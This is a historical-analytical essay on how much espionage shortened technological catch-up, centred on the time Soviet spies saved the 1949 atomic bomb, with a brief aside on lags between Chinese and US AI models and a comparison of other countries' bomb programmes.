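# How much espionage and technology theft have shortened catch-up times

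## What does it mean to say that theft saved an imitator time?

Technological espionage means secretly taking designs, data, materials or know-how from others. Countries and companies that lag in a technology have long used it to catch up, and the best-known case is the Soviet atomic bomb project of the 1940s. Historians and economists have since tried to estimate how much sooner such imitators succeeded than they would have on their own.

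Reported time savings range from several years to none. Stolen documents on the American F-18 combat jet saved the Soviet radar and aviation industries five years and 35 million rubles in developing countermeasures, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public warning about Soviet collection. In October 1941 Soviet agents in London sent Moscow a far more important document, the MAUD report, a secret British study which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it at first, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). German troops were nearing the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet project, first saw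 the report about a year after it arrived. Other Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

### Time saved and the independent baseline

Time saved is the difference between two dates:

time saved = independent baseline − actual date

The time saved is the difference between the actual date, when the imitator succeeded, and the independent baseline, when it would have succeeded without the stolen material. A firm that builds a copied engine in 2010, and would otherwise have built one in 2013, has saved three years. But the baseline has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what the firm would have done without the theft. If the evidence fits any baseline from 2011 to 2016, the theft saved between one and six years.

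Estimating the time saved also requires deciding what the imitator would have done without theft. The Diplomat notes that spying on West German industry crowded out some of East Germany's own research. Without spies, East German firms would probably have done more research themselves. A baseline that removes the spies but leaves everything else unchanged puts the catch-up date too late and so exaggerates the time saved.

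The time saved also depends on which achievement is being dated. American officials and scientists of the late 1940s kept predicting a Soviet bomb in "five years", but as the historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon*, they rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, a sizable stockpile or a means of delivery. A theft may bring forward the first test without bringing forward the stockpile. The length of the project also depends on when it is said to have started. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin counted three starts to the Soviet project, in 1940, 1943 and 1945. Five years from those dates is 1945, 1948 or 1950.

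### Lag and forward-looking gap

People who say that a follower is "three years behind" may mean that the leader reached the follower's present capability three years ago (the lag), or that the follower will need three years to reach the leader's present level (the forward-looking gap).

Suppose a leader builds a 100-kilowatt machine in 2020 and a 200-kilowatt machine in 2023. The follower builds its first 100-kilowatt machine in 2023 and, working alone, would reach 200 kilowatts in 2028. In 2023 its lag is three years and its forward-looking gap is five. If it steals the plans for the larger machine that year and finishes building it in 2026, the theft has saved two years and shortened the forward-looking gap from five years to three. The lag in 2023 is still three years. The follower may not have caught up in 2026, since the leader may have moved on to 300 kilowatts.

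An observer can measure a lag today but can only forecast a forward-looking gap. For AI systems, the analysis *How far behind are open models* measures the time from when a model from the leading group first passes a given test score to when a follower's model does the same. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed several such scores in January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That interval was the lag in January 2025 and also the forward-looking gap in September 2024, though nobody could have known it then. The two can differ widely at any one moment. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 (2026) put the Chinese lag at four to five months and the forward-looking gap at roughly nine to eleven.

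### Theft and the other channels

Knowledge also spreads without theft. Inventors publish in journals and patents. Companies sell machines and license methods. Rivals hire away staff, or they buy a product and reverse-engineer it, studying it to work out how it was made. Victorious armies carry off specialists and stocks of material. Rivals also learn something just from the news that a thing is possible.

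Imitators usually learn through several channels at once. A declassified CIA report on Soviet acquisitions lists lawful purchases and visits by scientists and students alongside illegal diversion of goods and clandestine operations. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American lines of business about seven ways of learning a competitor's technology, none of which was theft. On a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), the managers gave independent research the highest average for new products, 5.00, followed by reverse engineering at 4.83 and licensing at 4.62. Hiring a rival's researchers scored 4.08, and publications and technical meetings 4.07. Reverse engineering scored only 4.07 for new production processes, which a customer cannot take apart. These ratings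 are opinions about effectiveness, not measurements of time, but they suggest that an imitator without spies could still learn a good deal about a competitor's technology.

The Soviet bomb project used nearly every channel, so an estimate of what its spies contributed should exclude what it gained by other means. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb programme, which Soviet officials translated and distributed widely. They also recruited German specialists and found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov credited the oxide with saving a year on the first experimental reactor, Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

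Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb could be built. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) calls the weapon's feasibility "just a single bit of information", but a very valuable one. A government loses everything it has spent on a bomb programme if it stops short of success, so knowing that success is possible lets it commit much larger sums with less fear of waste.

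If an imitator would have learned a fact lawfully a year later, stealing it saves at most about a year. A spy who delivered the contents of the Smyth Report in June 1945 would have gained his employers two months, because the US government published the report that August.

### The critical path

A stolen secret may save an imitator no time, even if the imitator would not have learned it any other way. Some steps in a large project run in parallel, so the finish date depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. A secret saves time only if it shortens that chain.

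A hypothetical weapon needs a design, a stock of special material and final assembly. Design takes three years. Material production takes four years and runs in parallel with design. Assembly takes six months and cannot begin until both are complete. The project therefore takes as long as the slower of the first two steps, plus six months.

| What the imitator steals | Design (years) | Production (years) | Assembly (years) | Whole project (years) | Time saved (years) |
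|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | – |
| The design | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Plant data | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The stolen design removes two and a half years of work but does not shorten the schedule, because the designers finish early and wait for material. Plant data that cut production from four years to three save a full year. The time saved by one theft can also depend on another. If better plant data cut production to two years, an imitator that spent three years on its own design would still save only one year, but it would save two if it also had the stolen design.

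Projects can often be completed by more than one route, and a theft can save time by changing which route the imitator takes. Ord maps the bomb's prerequisites in a diagram that separates steps that are all necessary from steps that can substitute for one another. A programme needed either enriched uranium or plutonium, and a plutonium reactor could use either graphite or heavy water. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and rejected it. They never discovered the mistake, so they remained dependent on heavy water, which was scarce. British scientists made the same error until the Americans corrected them. Stealing one accurate measurement from an American laboratory might have helped Germany more than stealing a crate of blueprints.

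The time an imitator spends checking stolen material can offset the time that theft saves. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Beria set up parallel laboratories to verify the material from his spies. The documents were incomplete and often out of date, and none gave the scale of the factories. If the rest of the project has to wait for such checks, they reduce the saving, and a false lead can make the project take longer than it would have without the theft.

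### What the imitator must bring

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and that documents do not fully record. A plant manual may give the correct temperature but leave out the adjustments that an experienced operator makes without thinking. An imitator who steals the manual still has to learn those adjustments or hire someone who already knows them.

Absorptive capacity is the imitator's ability to understand, check and use outside knowledge. It comes largely from doing research, which is one reason a company may study a problem that a competitor has already solved. Kurchatov could judge the MAUD report quickly because Soviet physicists had already worked on nuclear chain reactions.

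### Four ways to estimate the saving

The most common method is expert judgement. A historian or engineer who knows the project estimates when it would have succeeded unaided. Holloway, for example, believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet programme, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Such judgements draw on details that no formula captures, but their record is poor where events have tested them. American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. Gordin reports that General Leslie Groves, who directed the American programme and knew more about it than anyone, gave three different ranges within three months of 1945, the last of them fifteen to twenty years. The Soviet test came in 1949. None of the forecasters explicitly allowed for spies, so they were in effect estimating when the Soviets would succeed unaided.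 Their error therefore combines the effect of espionage with their misjudgement of Soviet industry. Historians have archives that Groves lacked, but no event can test their estimates of when the project would have succeeded without espionage.

Some imitators develop their own design while copying a stolen one, and an estimator can use the date they finish their own as the baseline. This baseline rests on something that happened. But it will be too late if managers cut resources for the team working on that design once the copy looks promising, and too early if the team learns from tests of the copy. An estimator may also mistake time saved on the design for time saved on the whole project. In the example above, the imitator's own design takes three years and the stolen one six months, so the comparison gives a saving of two and a half years, even though the theft does not shorten the project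 at all.

A comparison with imitators who had no spies avoids relying on a single project, but it is hard to find countries that differ only in espionage. Ord dates the first fission bombs to 1945 for the United States, 1949 for the Soviet Union, 1952 for Britain, 1960 for France and 1964 for China. Britain came three years after the Soviet Union even though its scientists had worked inside the American programme. Differences in money, uranium and political urgency can easily outweigh the effect of spying, and the countries without spies had other kinds of outside help.

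Where records of many thefts survive, economists can test whether the industries that received more stolen information advanced faster afterwards. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) did this for East Germany in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. They used a database of 189,725 pieces of information that East Germany's foreign intelligence sources gathered between 1970 and 1989, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity (output per unit of combined labour and capital) would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

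A large sample reduces the weight of any one anecdote, but the baseline is still a problem because spymasters may send agents after industries that were about to advance anyway. The result is also a productivity ratio, which has to be converted into years. If East Germany could have raised that ratio by 2 percent a year unaided, the estimated effect would equal about seven years of progress; at 1 percent a year, it would equal about fourteen. If the ratio would not have risen at all, the effect cannot be converted into years.

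### Money and uncertainty

Theft can help an imitator without making it finish sooner. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Kurchatov wrote that intelligence had allowed his project to "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Skipping any phase that was not holding up the project's completion would have saved labour and money, but not time.

Theft can also reduce uncertainty. Suppose an imitator faces two equally promising routes. One leads to success in four years, and the other to a dead end after two. If the imitator can afford only one route at a time, it finishes in four years when it guesses right and in six when it guesses wrong. A stolen report that identifies the right route saves it two years if it would have guessed wrong and nothing otherwise, or one year on average. A richer imitator would pursue both routes at once and finish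 in four years either way, so the report would save it only the cost of the dead end.

The United States developed uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel. According to Ord, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route. A follower who knew that plutonium worked could have skipped the uranium route, but Soviet leaders paid for both even though they already had the American plutonium design.

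## How many years did spies save the Soviet atomic bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Soviet physicists had copied the American plutonium bomb from descriptions that spies sent to Moscow. Estimates of the time the spies saved range from nothing to ten years, though most people who knew the project put it between one and three. The dates when the Soviets obtained their uranium, plutonium and a finished design point to the lower half of that range.

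### What the spies took

About 200,000 people worked on the wartime bomb effort of the United States, Britain and Canada. Only a few hundred of them knew enough to give away much of value, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Several of those people worked for Soviet intelligence, and spies in the project delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material.

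Klaus Fuchs was the most important spy. He was a German-born physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain and volunteered his help to the Soviets. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which separates the light and heavy forms of uranium by pushing a uranium gas through fine filters. From August 1944 to June 1946 he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and he sent Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who approached Soviet intelligence in 1944 at age 19, supplied a second description, along with information about uranium separation. Having two sources helped because Kurchatov feared at first that the Americans had fabricated the material to mislead Soviet scientists.

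David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, made moulds for the bomb's explosive parts. He handed over sketches and a piece of the triggering mechanism. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought his sketches were worth little compared with Fuchs's figures. A Soviet official asked Greenglass for a formula he did not understand. Another later told the courier who served both Fuchs and Greenglass that a second visit to Greenglass was not worth the trouble.

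Other spies reported on the factories. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, passed on data about the reactor at Chalk River and tiny samples of enriched uranium. He had also visited the reactor laboratory in Chicago and knew some of the problems engineers had solved in building the American plutonium plant at Hanford. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Americans enriched uranium. George Koval and Oscar Seborer also spied inside the project. Both later moved to the Soviet bloc, where officials distrusted them and made little use of what they knew.

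Much of the early intelligence concerned production. Kurchatov had studied 237 reports from the United States by July 1943, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), a history by a former Soviet economist who drew on Russian publications of the 1990s. Of these, 55 covered uranium chemistry, 29 gaseous diffusion, 29 graphite reactors, and only ten the design of a uranium bomb. Plans of the plutonium bomb reached Moscow in 1945, and that October Beria received a version detailed enough for Soviet scientists to duplicate, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, an article on the Atomic Archive website.

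### Why the design mattered

An atomic bomb has to bring enough uranium-235 or plutonium together quickly enough to cause a runaway chain reaction. A gun-type bomb does this by firing one piece of uranium into another. The design is simple, but it needs a large amount of uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest.

Plutonium is easier to obtain. It forms when ordinary uranium sits in a running reactor, and chemists can then extract it. But plutonium gives off stray neutrons, which would start the reaction before the two halves of a gun-type bomb had met, and the bomb would fizzle. A plutonium bomb therefore needs an implosion design, in which explosives surround the core and squeeze it evenly from every side. Getting the explosives to do this was one of the hardest problems Los Alamos solved.

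The Soviets had good reason to choose plutonium. Gordin reports that an Anglo-American body under Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), a study in the CIA's journal, the best American supplies contained at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing one or two percent. This ore could fuel a plutonium reactor, but enriching enough of it for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

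Soviet engineers were also working on a uranium bomb. A government decree of February 1948 called for the plutonium bomb by March 1949 and the uranium bomb by December 1949. But Shamberg reports that the new diffusion plant kept breaking down and at first reached only 75 percent uranium-235, when a bomb needed 94 percent. A second plant, which used a huge electromagnet, had to enrich the uranium the rest of the way. If the Soviets had lacked a working implosion design in 1949, they could not have kept to their schedule by switching to uranium.

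### How Soviet scientists checked the plans

Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, saw the stolen sketches in the summer of 1945. He told the journalist Andrew Higgins, for *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that they were very helpful but incomplete. They came without all of the calculations behind them, so his group "had to repeat all the work done by the Americans" to rule out disinformation. Shamberg adds that the designers had data on the shape of the nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it.

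Secrecy about the intelligence added to the work. Kurchatov received all of it and passed parts to Khariton and a few others. Everyone else received general instructions and had to justify each component with their own experiments. Many of them learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

The experiments took place at Sarov, a closed town about 400 kilometres from Moscow, where laboratories began work in the spring of 1947. Arkady Brisch, who took part, describes them in *How Our Nuclear Weapon Was Born*. Nobody on the research staff had worked with explosives, let alone measured events that last a millionth of a second. The staff built their own instruments, one of them around a captured German tube, and made explosive charges in laboratory fume cupboards. A few charges went off by accident. In 1948 another laboratory's results cast doubt on their measurements,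 and Brisch had to lead new experiments with a different method.

Because of such checks, Gordin calls it an open question in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) whether the Soviets saved any time at all, though he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". But the checking took less work than inventing the bomb would have, since the scientists knew from the start which arrangement to test. They would also have needed Brisch's instruments for a bomb of their own design. Only the extra work that the stolen plans caused should count against the time they saved, and that was probably much less than the total work spent on experiments.

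A proven design also saved time by reducing the risk of a failed test, which would have used up a core that had taken months to make. If a new design had a one-in-four chance of failing and a replacement core took eight months, a proven design would have saved two months on average. The scientists had personal reasons to avoid the risk too. Veterans of the project recalled that Beria kept a list under which the people due for the highest honours if the test succeeded would be executed if it failed.

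The physicist Peter Kapitsa, who sat on the committee that ran the project, opposed copying the Americans. He wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that the American way was "very long and expensive" and that Soviet scientists should find their own. The government removed him from the committee the next month. Khariton had been working on a Soviet design, but he accepted the decision to begin with a bomb that was known to work.

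### What the Smyth Report added

The official Smyth Report gave the Soviets some of the help they would otherwise have needed from spies. Groves allowed its publication because he wanted a clear line between what former project employees could discuss and what they had to keep secret. He thought the real secrets were advanced technical ones. His critics replied that even a general outline of the American programme would save a rival time. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong, because the Soviets used the report as a guide to methods of separating uranium, a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of new engineers.

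Shamberg credits the report with leading the Soviets to choose gaseous diffusion as their main method of enriching uranium. That choice cannot have affected the date of the first test, since the first bomb used plutonium. The report may still have affected the date by serving as a textbook, because the plutonium plants also needed engineers who understood the subject.

The spies deserve little credit for anything in the Smyth Report, which the Soviets had translated by the end of 1945. Nunn May said after his arrest that most of what he had given away was the kind of information that soon appeared in print. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not believe him, because he had seen a great deal that was still secret in 1951. The Smyth Report left out the implosion method altogether, so that was the spies' clearest contribution after 1945.

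### The estimates

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway writes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That would put the saving at 16 to 40 months, depending on when in those two years the test would have taken place. He points to the strength of Soviet physics and chemistry before the war. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, for example, had published calculations of nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. Holloway bases his dates on well-informed judgement rather than a step-by-step schedule for an unaided project.

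The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in April 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by "18 months as a minimum". To support this estimate, it argued that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets learned through espionage by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951.

That comparison only weakly supports a Soviet figure. The Americans had built plants for three different methods of separating uranium, and the committee reasoned that the Soviets could skip the inferior ones. But the Americans built their plants at the same time, so skipping two of them would mainly have saved money. The Soviets also pursued more than the best American methods, building an electromagnetic separation plant as well as a diffusion plant and developing heavy-water reactors alongside graphite ones.

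The committee's list of spies does not fit the first test very well either. It included Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the test, but the committee had no proof that he had spied before then. Hall was missing from the list because his espionage became public only in 1995. The 18 months also referred to the Soviet atomic programme in general, not specifically to its first explosion. In June 1951 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Parliament that his government could only imagine what the Soviets knew about atomic energy, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951).

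The committee's report also quotes a looser guess by William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter who had visited Los Alamos during the war. Laurence wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues there thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least a year, but Laurence believed it was at least three years and possibly as many as ten. A saving of ten years would mean that Soviet physicists needed until 1959 to build a bomb unaided, which is hard to reconcile with their 1951 test of a bomb they had designed themselves.

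Soviet participants disagree about how much time espionage saved. Khariton told Higgins that the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". Brisch writes that many competent scientists put the gain at "only a year at the most". He also reports that Fuchs claimed only to have helped Soviet researchers avoid errors and dead ends.

Khariton and Smirnov had a reason to play down the spies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former intelligence officers claimed that they, not the physicists, were the true fathers of the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov wrote *The Khariton version* to refute them. Even the Russian foreign intelligence service sided with the scientists. Its deputy head said that no one could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. A later Russian history, Goncharov and Ryabev's *The development of the first Soviet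 atomic bomb* (2001), begins its account of the ideas behind the bomb in 1939, two years before the first British secrets reached Moscow.

Khariton's estimate carries some weight because he gave the spies more credit than he needed to in defending his own profession's side of the quarrel, and because he was one of the few people who had seen the stolen plans at the time. But he was 89 when he gave it, more than forty years after the test, and he may have been thinking of the time saved on the design, which was his own part of the work. Brisch's "year at the most" refers to the manufacture of the bomb, so it may leave out some of what intelligence contributed to the reactors and chemical plants.

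| Source | Time saved | Date of a first test without spies |
|---|---|---|
| Gordin | Possibly none | Possibly 1949 |
| Brisch | At most 1 year | By August 1950 |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | February 1951 or later |
| Holloway | 16 to 40 months | 1951 or 1952 |
| Khariton | 2 to 3 years | August 1951 to August 1952 |
| Laurence | 3 to 10 years | 1952 to 1959 |

### The Soviet design of 1951

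The Soviets tested a bomb of their own design on 24 September 1951. It weighed about half as much as the copy and was about twice as powerful. If this was the bomb they would have built without spies, the stolen plans saved 25 months, which is close to Khariton's and Holloway's estimates.

But 1951 may be too late a baseline. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov wrote that the decision to copy the American bomb forced their colleagues to slow down work on the Soviet design. Experiments on it began only in the spring of 1948, a year after the laboratories at Sarov opened. The design was also more ambitious than a first bomb needed to be. Without an American plan to copy, the government would have put its best people on a Soviet design from the start, and might have accepted a heavier and less powerful bomb to have one sooner.

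In other ways the date may be too early. The designers had the American plans to compare with their own. They could use the instruments and the experience with explosives from the copying project, and they had seen one bomb work before they tested theirs. A team without any of this would have made more mistakes.

The Soviet design took about three and a half years to go from first experiments to a test. If that work had begun when Sarov's laboratories opened in the spring of 1947, it would have finished in the autumn of 1950, about a year after the actual first test. This estimate allows for the design's late start but not for the help the team got from the American plans. Without spies, a design would therefore have been ready about one to two years after the actual first test, or later if that help was large.

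### Did the design or the plutonium set the date?

The stolen plans saved time only if working out the design without them would have delayed the bomb. The Soviet project also had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Most of the dates come from Shamberg.

| Date | Uranium and plutonium | Bomb design |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1945 | German uranium reaches the Soviet Union | American plans reach Soviet scientists |
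| December 1946 | First experimental reactor starts | |
| Spring 1947 | | Research begins at Sarov |
| June 1948 | Production reactor reaches full power | |
| July 1948 | | Designers settle the mass of the plutonium charge |
| January 1949 | Reactor closes for major repairs | Designers solve the remaining design problems |
| February 1949 | Chemical plant delivers its first plutonium product | Tests of the bomb's parts continue |
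| March 1949 | Reactor restarts | |
| April 1949 | First plutonium metal | |
| August 1949 | Plutonium parts for the bomb ready | First test |

A shortage of uranium delayed the project in its early years. Kurchatov had decided by 1943 that plutonium was the main goal, but his experimental reactor needed about 50 tons of pure uranium metal. Soviet metallurgists produced their first ingot, which weighed little more than a kilogram, in December 1944. Miners in the Pamirs were still sending ore down mountain paths on donkeys and camels. The reactor eventually ran on uranium that Soviet teams had found in Germany.

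Stolen information could do little to speed up a project in this state. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists. Stalin made the bomb a national priority only after Hiroshima, when he gave Beria's committee almost unlimited powers. The secrets that arrived before August 1945 may have helped Kurchatov choose a route to the bomb, but he lacked the staff and uranium to follow it quickly.

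The uranium supply improved rapidly after the war, mostly because the Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe. In 1948 Soviet mines in Central Asia produced 136 tons of uranium, while East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland provided 447 tons. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the plutonium complex in the Urals.

Plutonium again held up the project in 1949. The designers had solved their problems by January, but the plutonium parts were not ready until early August. If the design was simply waiting for the plutonium, it could have been finished about seven months later without delaying the explosion. But Shamberg also says that the team ran a large programme of tests between January and August. If these tests could not have been shortened, every month of delay in the design would have postponed the explosion by a month.

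| Extra time needed for a design without spies | Delay to the first test if the design had 7 months to spare | Delay if it had none |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 17 months | 24 months |

If a Soviet design would have been ready one to two years later, the stolen plans brought the first test forward by five months to two years.

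Intelligence may also have sped up plutonium production. Khariton and Smirnov acknowledged that it contributed to the foundations of the Soviet atomic industry, and Kurchatov had dozens of American reports on reactors and uranium chemistry. Soviet specialists claimed that they took six months in 1946 to work out how to make uranium metal, compared with 23 months in the United States. But German specialists under Nikolaus Riehl worked on the same problem, and Riehl received the highest Soviet civilian award for it. The records do not show how much of the gain came from spies and how much from Riehl.

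If plutonium production would also have taken longer without spies, that delay would have overlapped with the delay in the design, so the two should not be added, but a saving close to zero would be less likely. The spies saved no time only if the Soviets could have finished their own design and produced the plutonium by August 1949 without stolen help. A saving of three years would mean that one of these tasks would have taken until 1952, yet Soviet scientists tested a much better bomb of their own in 1951. A saving of one to two years fits the evidence best.

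The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first reactor, in December 1946, to their first test, in August 1949. The Americans had taken just over 31 months, from December 1942 to July 1945. The Soviets had the stolen plans, but they also had worse ore, a war-damaged economy and fewer resources to spare. Espionage may have roughly made up for these handicaps, or building reactors and extracting plutonium may have taken about two and a half years whatever the builders knew about the bomb.

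### Why American forecasts are a poor baseline

One possible baseline is the American forecasts, which did not allow for spies. In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Measured against the mid-1953 date, the saving would be almost four years.

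The subtraction fails because the analysts were wrong about uranium. Steury shows that they relied on prewar geological surveys and believed that the Soviets had too little ore to make a bomb soon. They trusted the surveys over a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, who told them that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Such calcium had no likely use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of it a month.

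They also thought that the shortage of ore cancelled out any help the Soviets had received from spies or German scientists, so assuming more help from spies would not have changed their date by much. British intelligence also based its forecast of a bomb by January 1951 mainly on the supply of uranium.

American officials had underestimated the spying as well. The Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, said that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. But the forecasts would have been wrong about the date of the Soviet bomb even if nothing had leaked, because they misjudged the Soviet reactor programme.

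In June 1947, CIA analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor like the first American one, and that they would progress from there at the American pace. This gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. But the Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, five months earlier than the analysts assumed. With the right starting date, the same calculation would have given August 1949, the month of the actual test, without any correction for espionage.

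Some physicists outside the intelligence services came closer. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had assessed what various countries would need to build a bomb, predicted in 1946 that it would take five years, which meant 1951. This matches the early end of Holloway's range but is only weak confirmation. Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves had focused on, such as uranium and heavy industry, did slow the Soviets most. Physicists paid less attention to these obstacles, and their predictions were more accurate because Stalin was willing to overcome the obstacles at enormous human cost.

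### Did two years matter in Korea?

If spies saved the Soviets a year or two, they may have influenced Stalin's decision in 1950 to support a North Korean invasion of South Korea. He had earlier refused because he feared that the United States would intervene. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev argue in *Spies* (2009) that he changed his mind partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to keep the Americans out.

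North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. If spies saved more than ten months, then without them Stalin would have had to decide whether to support the invasion before he had a tested bomb. Most of the estimates are longer than ten months, and even Brisch's upper limit is a year. By this argument, the war might have started later or not at all.

Even if the spies saved less time than that, they may have affected the decision by making the date of the bomb more certain. A leader can plan more confidently if he knows his scientists are copying a bomb that has already worked than if he is waiting for an untried design.

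But the Communist victory in the Chinese civil war in 1949 had also changed the situation by giving North Korea a friendly power on its border. Gordin argues that Stalin did not think nuclear weapons were very important strategically in themselves, although he understood how important the Americans thought they were.

The Soviet Union also had almost no nuclear force in 1950. Khariton suggested to Higgins that plutonium was so scarce that Moscow had no bombs between the tests of 1949 and 1951. Shamberg writes that the Sarov workshops built some in 1950, but that workers dismantled and stored them without delivering any to the armed forces. The deterrent that Stalin is supposed to have relied on was therefore little more than one successful test and American uncertainty about what had followed it.

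The Soviet bomb did not deter the United States, which sent troops to Korea within days of the invasion. The argument could still be right, because it depends on what Stalin expected beforehand. But he had several reasons to change his mind between his refusal and his approval, and no one can say whether he would have refused again without the bomb. Even if he had refused, Kim Il Sung would still have wanted to conquer the South, and a first Soviet test in 1951 might only have postponed the war.

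## How long did other countries take to build the bomb with more or less outside help?

If stolen plans saved the Soviet Union a year or two, countries without such plans should have taken longer to build a bomb. Most did, though the countries also differed in ways other than their access to outside knowledge.

The table below measures time from each government's decision to build a bomb. For the United States, the count starts in September 1942, when, as Ord notes, Groves took charge and the project received top priority. Pakistan's row ends in December 1984, when its scientists reportedly had a usable weapon, rather than at its first test in May 1998.

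| Country | Decision | First test or usable weapon | Years | Years from another starting date | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1942 | July 1945 | 2.8 | 5.7 from the first government committee (October 1939) | British theory |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | 6.5 from the start of Kurchatov's project (February 1943) | Stolen plans, the Smyth Report, German uranium and specialists |
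| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 | About 11 from Churchill's authorisation (1941) | Its scientists' wartime work in the American project |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 | 1.8 from the order to prepare a test (April 1958) | Published research, scientists who had worked in wartime Canada |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 5.3 from the Soviet refusal to send a sample bomb (June 1959) | Soviet plants, training and design information |
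| Pakistan | January 1972 | December 1984 | 12.9 | 9.0 from Khan's return with stolen designs (December 1975) | Stolen centrifuge designs, imported parts, Chinese uranium and a Chinese bomb design |

Which country ranks as faster can depend on the starting date. China took almost twice as long as France from decision to test, but only slightly longer if China's time is counted from the Soviet Union's refusal to send a sample bomb. France's first test came 5.1 years after the first secret authorisation of weapons work, 1.8 years after the order to prepare a test, and more than 14 years after its atomic energy commission was founded in October 1945.

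The United States finished fastest, although it was the only one of the six that did not know a bomb would work. British scientists helped by telling the Americans that a bomb needed fast neutrons. For two years the Americans had considered only a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have fizzled. But money made a larger difference. Ord calculates that the American programme spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. The British project cost roughly 11 percent of one ministry's budget between 1946 and 1952, according to the UK Defence Journal.

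The countries also differed in urgency and industrial base. The United States was at war and had the world's largest economy, while Pakistan was at peace for most of its programme and had to buy many parts abroad. With only six countries and so many differences between them, no calculation can separate the effect of outside knowledge from the rest. Studying each programme individually is more informative, because the records show which tasks outside help shortened and which tasks delayed the bomb.

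### Britain and France

Britain lawfully learned more about the American bomb than any other country. Churchill authorised a British bomb in 1941, and in 1943 he and Roosevelt agreed to merge the work into the Manhattan Project, according to the UK Government's *The History of the UK’s Nuclear Weapons Programme*. William Penney, who later led the British project, worked at Los Alamos and sat on the committee that listed Japanese cities as targets. He watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane and then surveyed the damage on the ground, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. But the Americans did not let British scientists into the factories that made plutonium.

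The partnership ended in August 1946, when President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act. The writer Andrew Brown notes that under the act, anyone who passed on restricted atomic data could face the death penalty. Britain could not recover many of its own documents from the United States.

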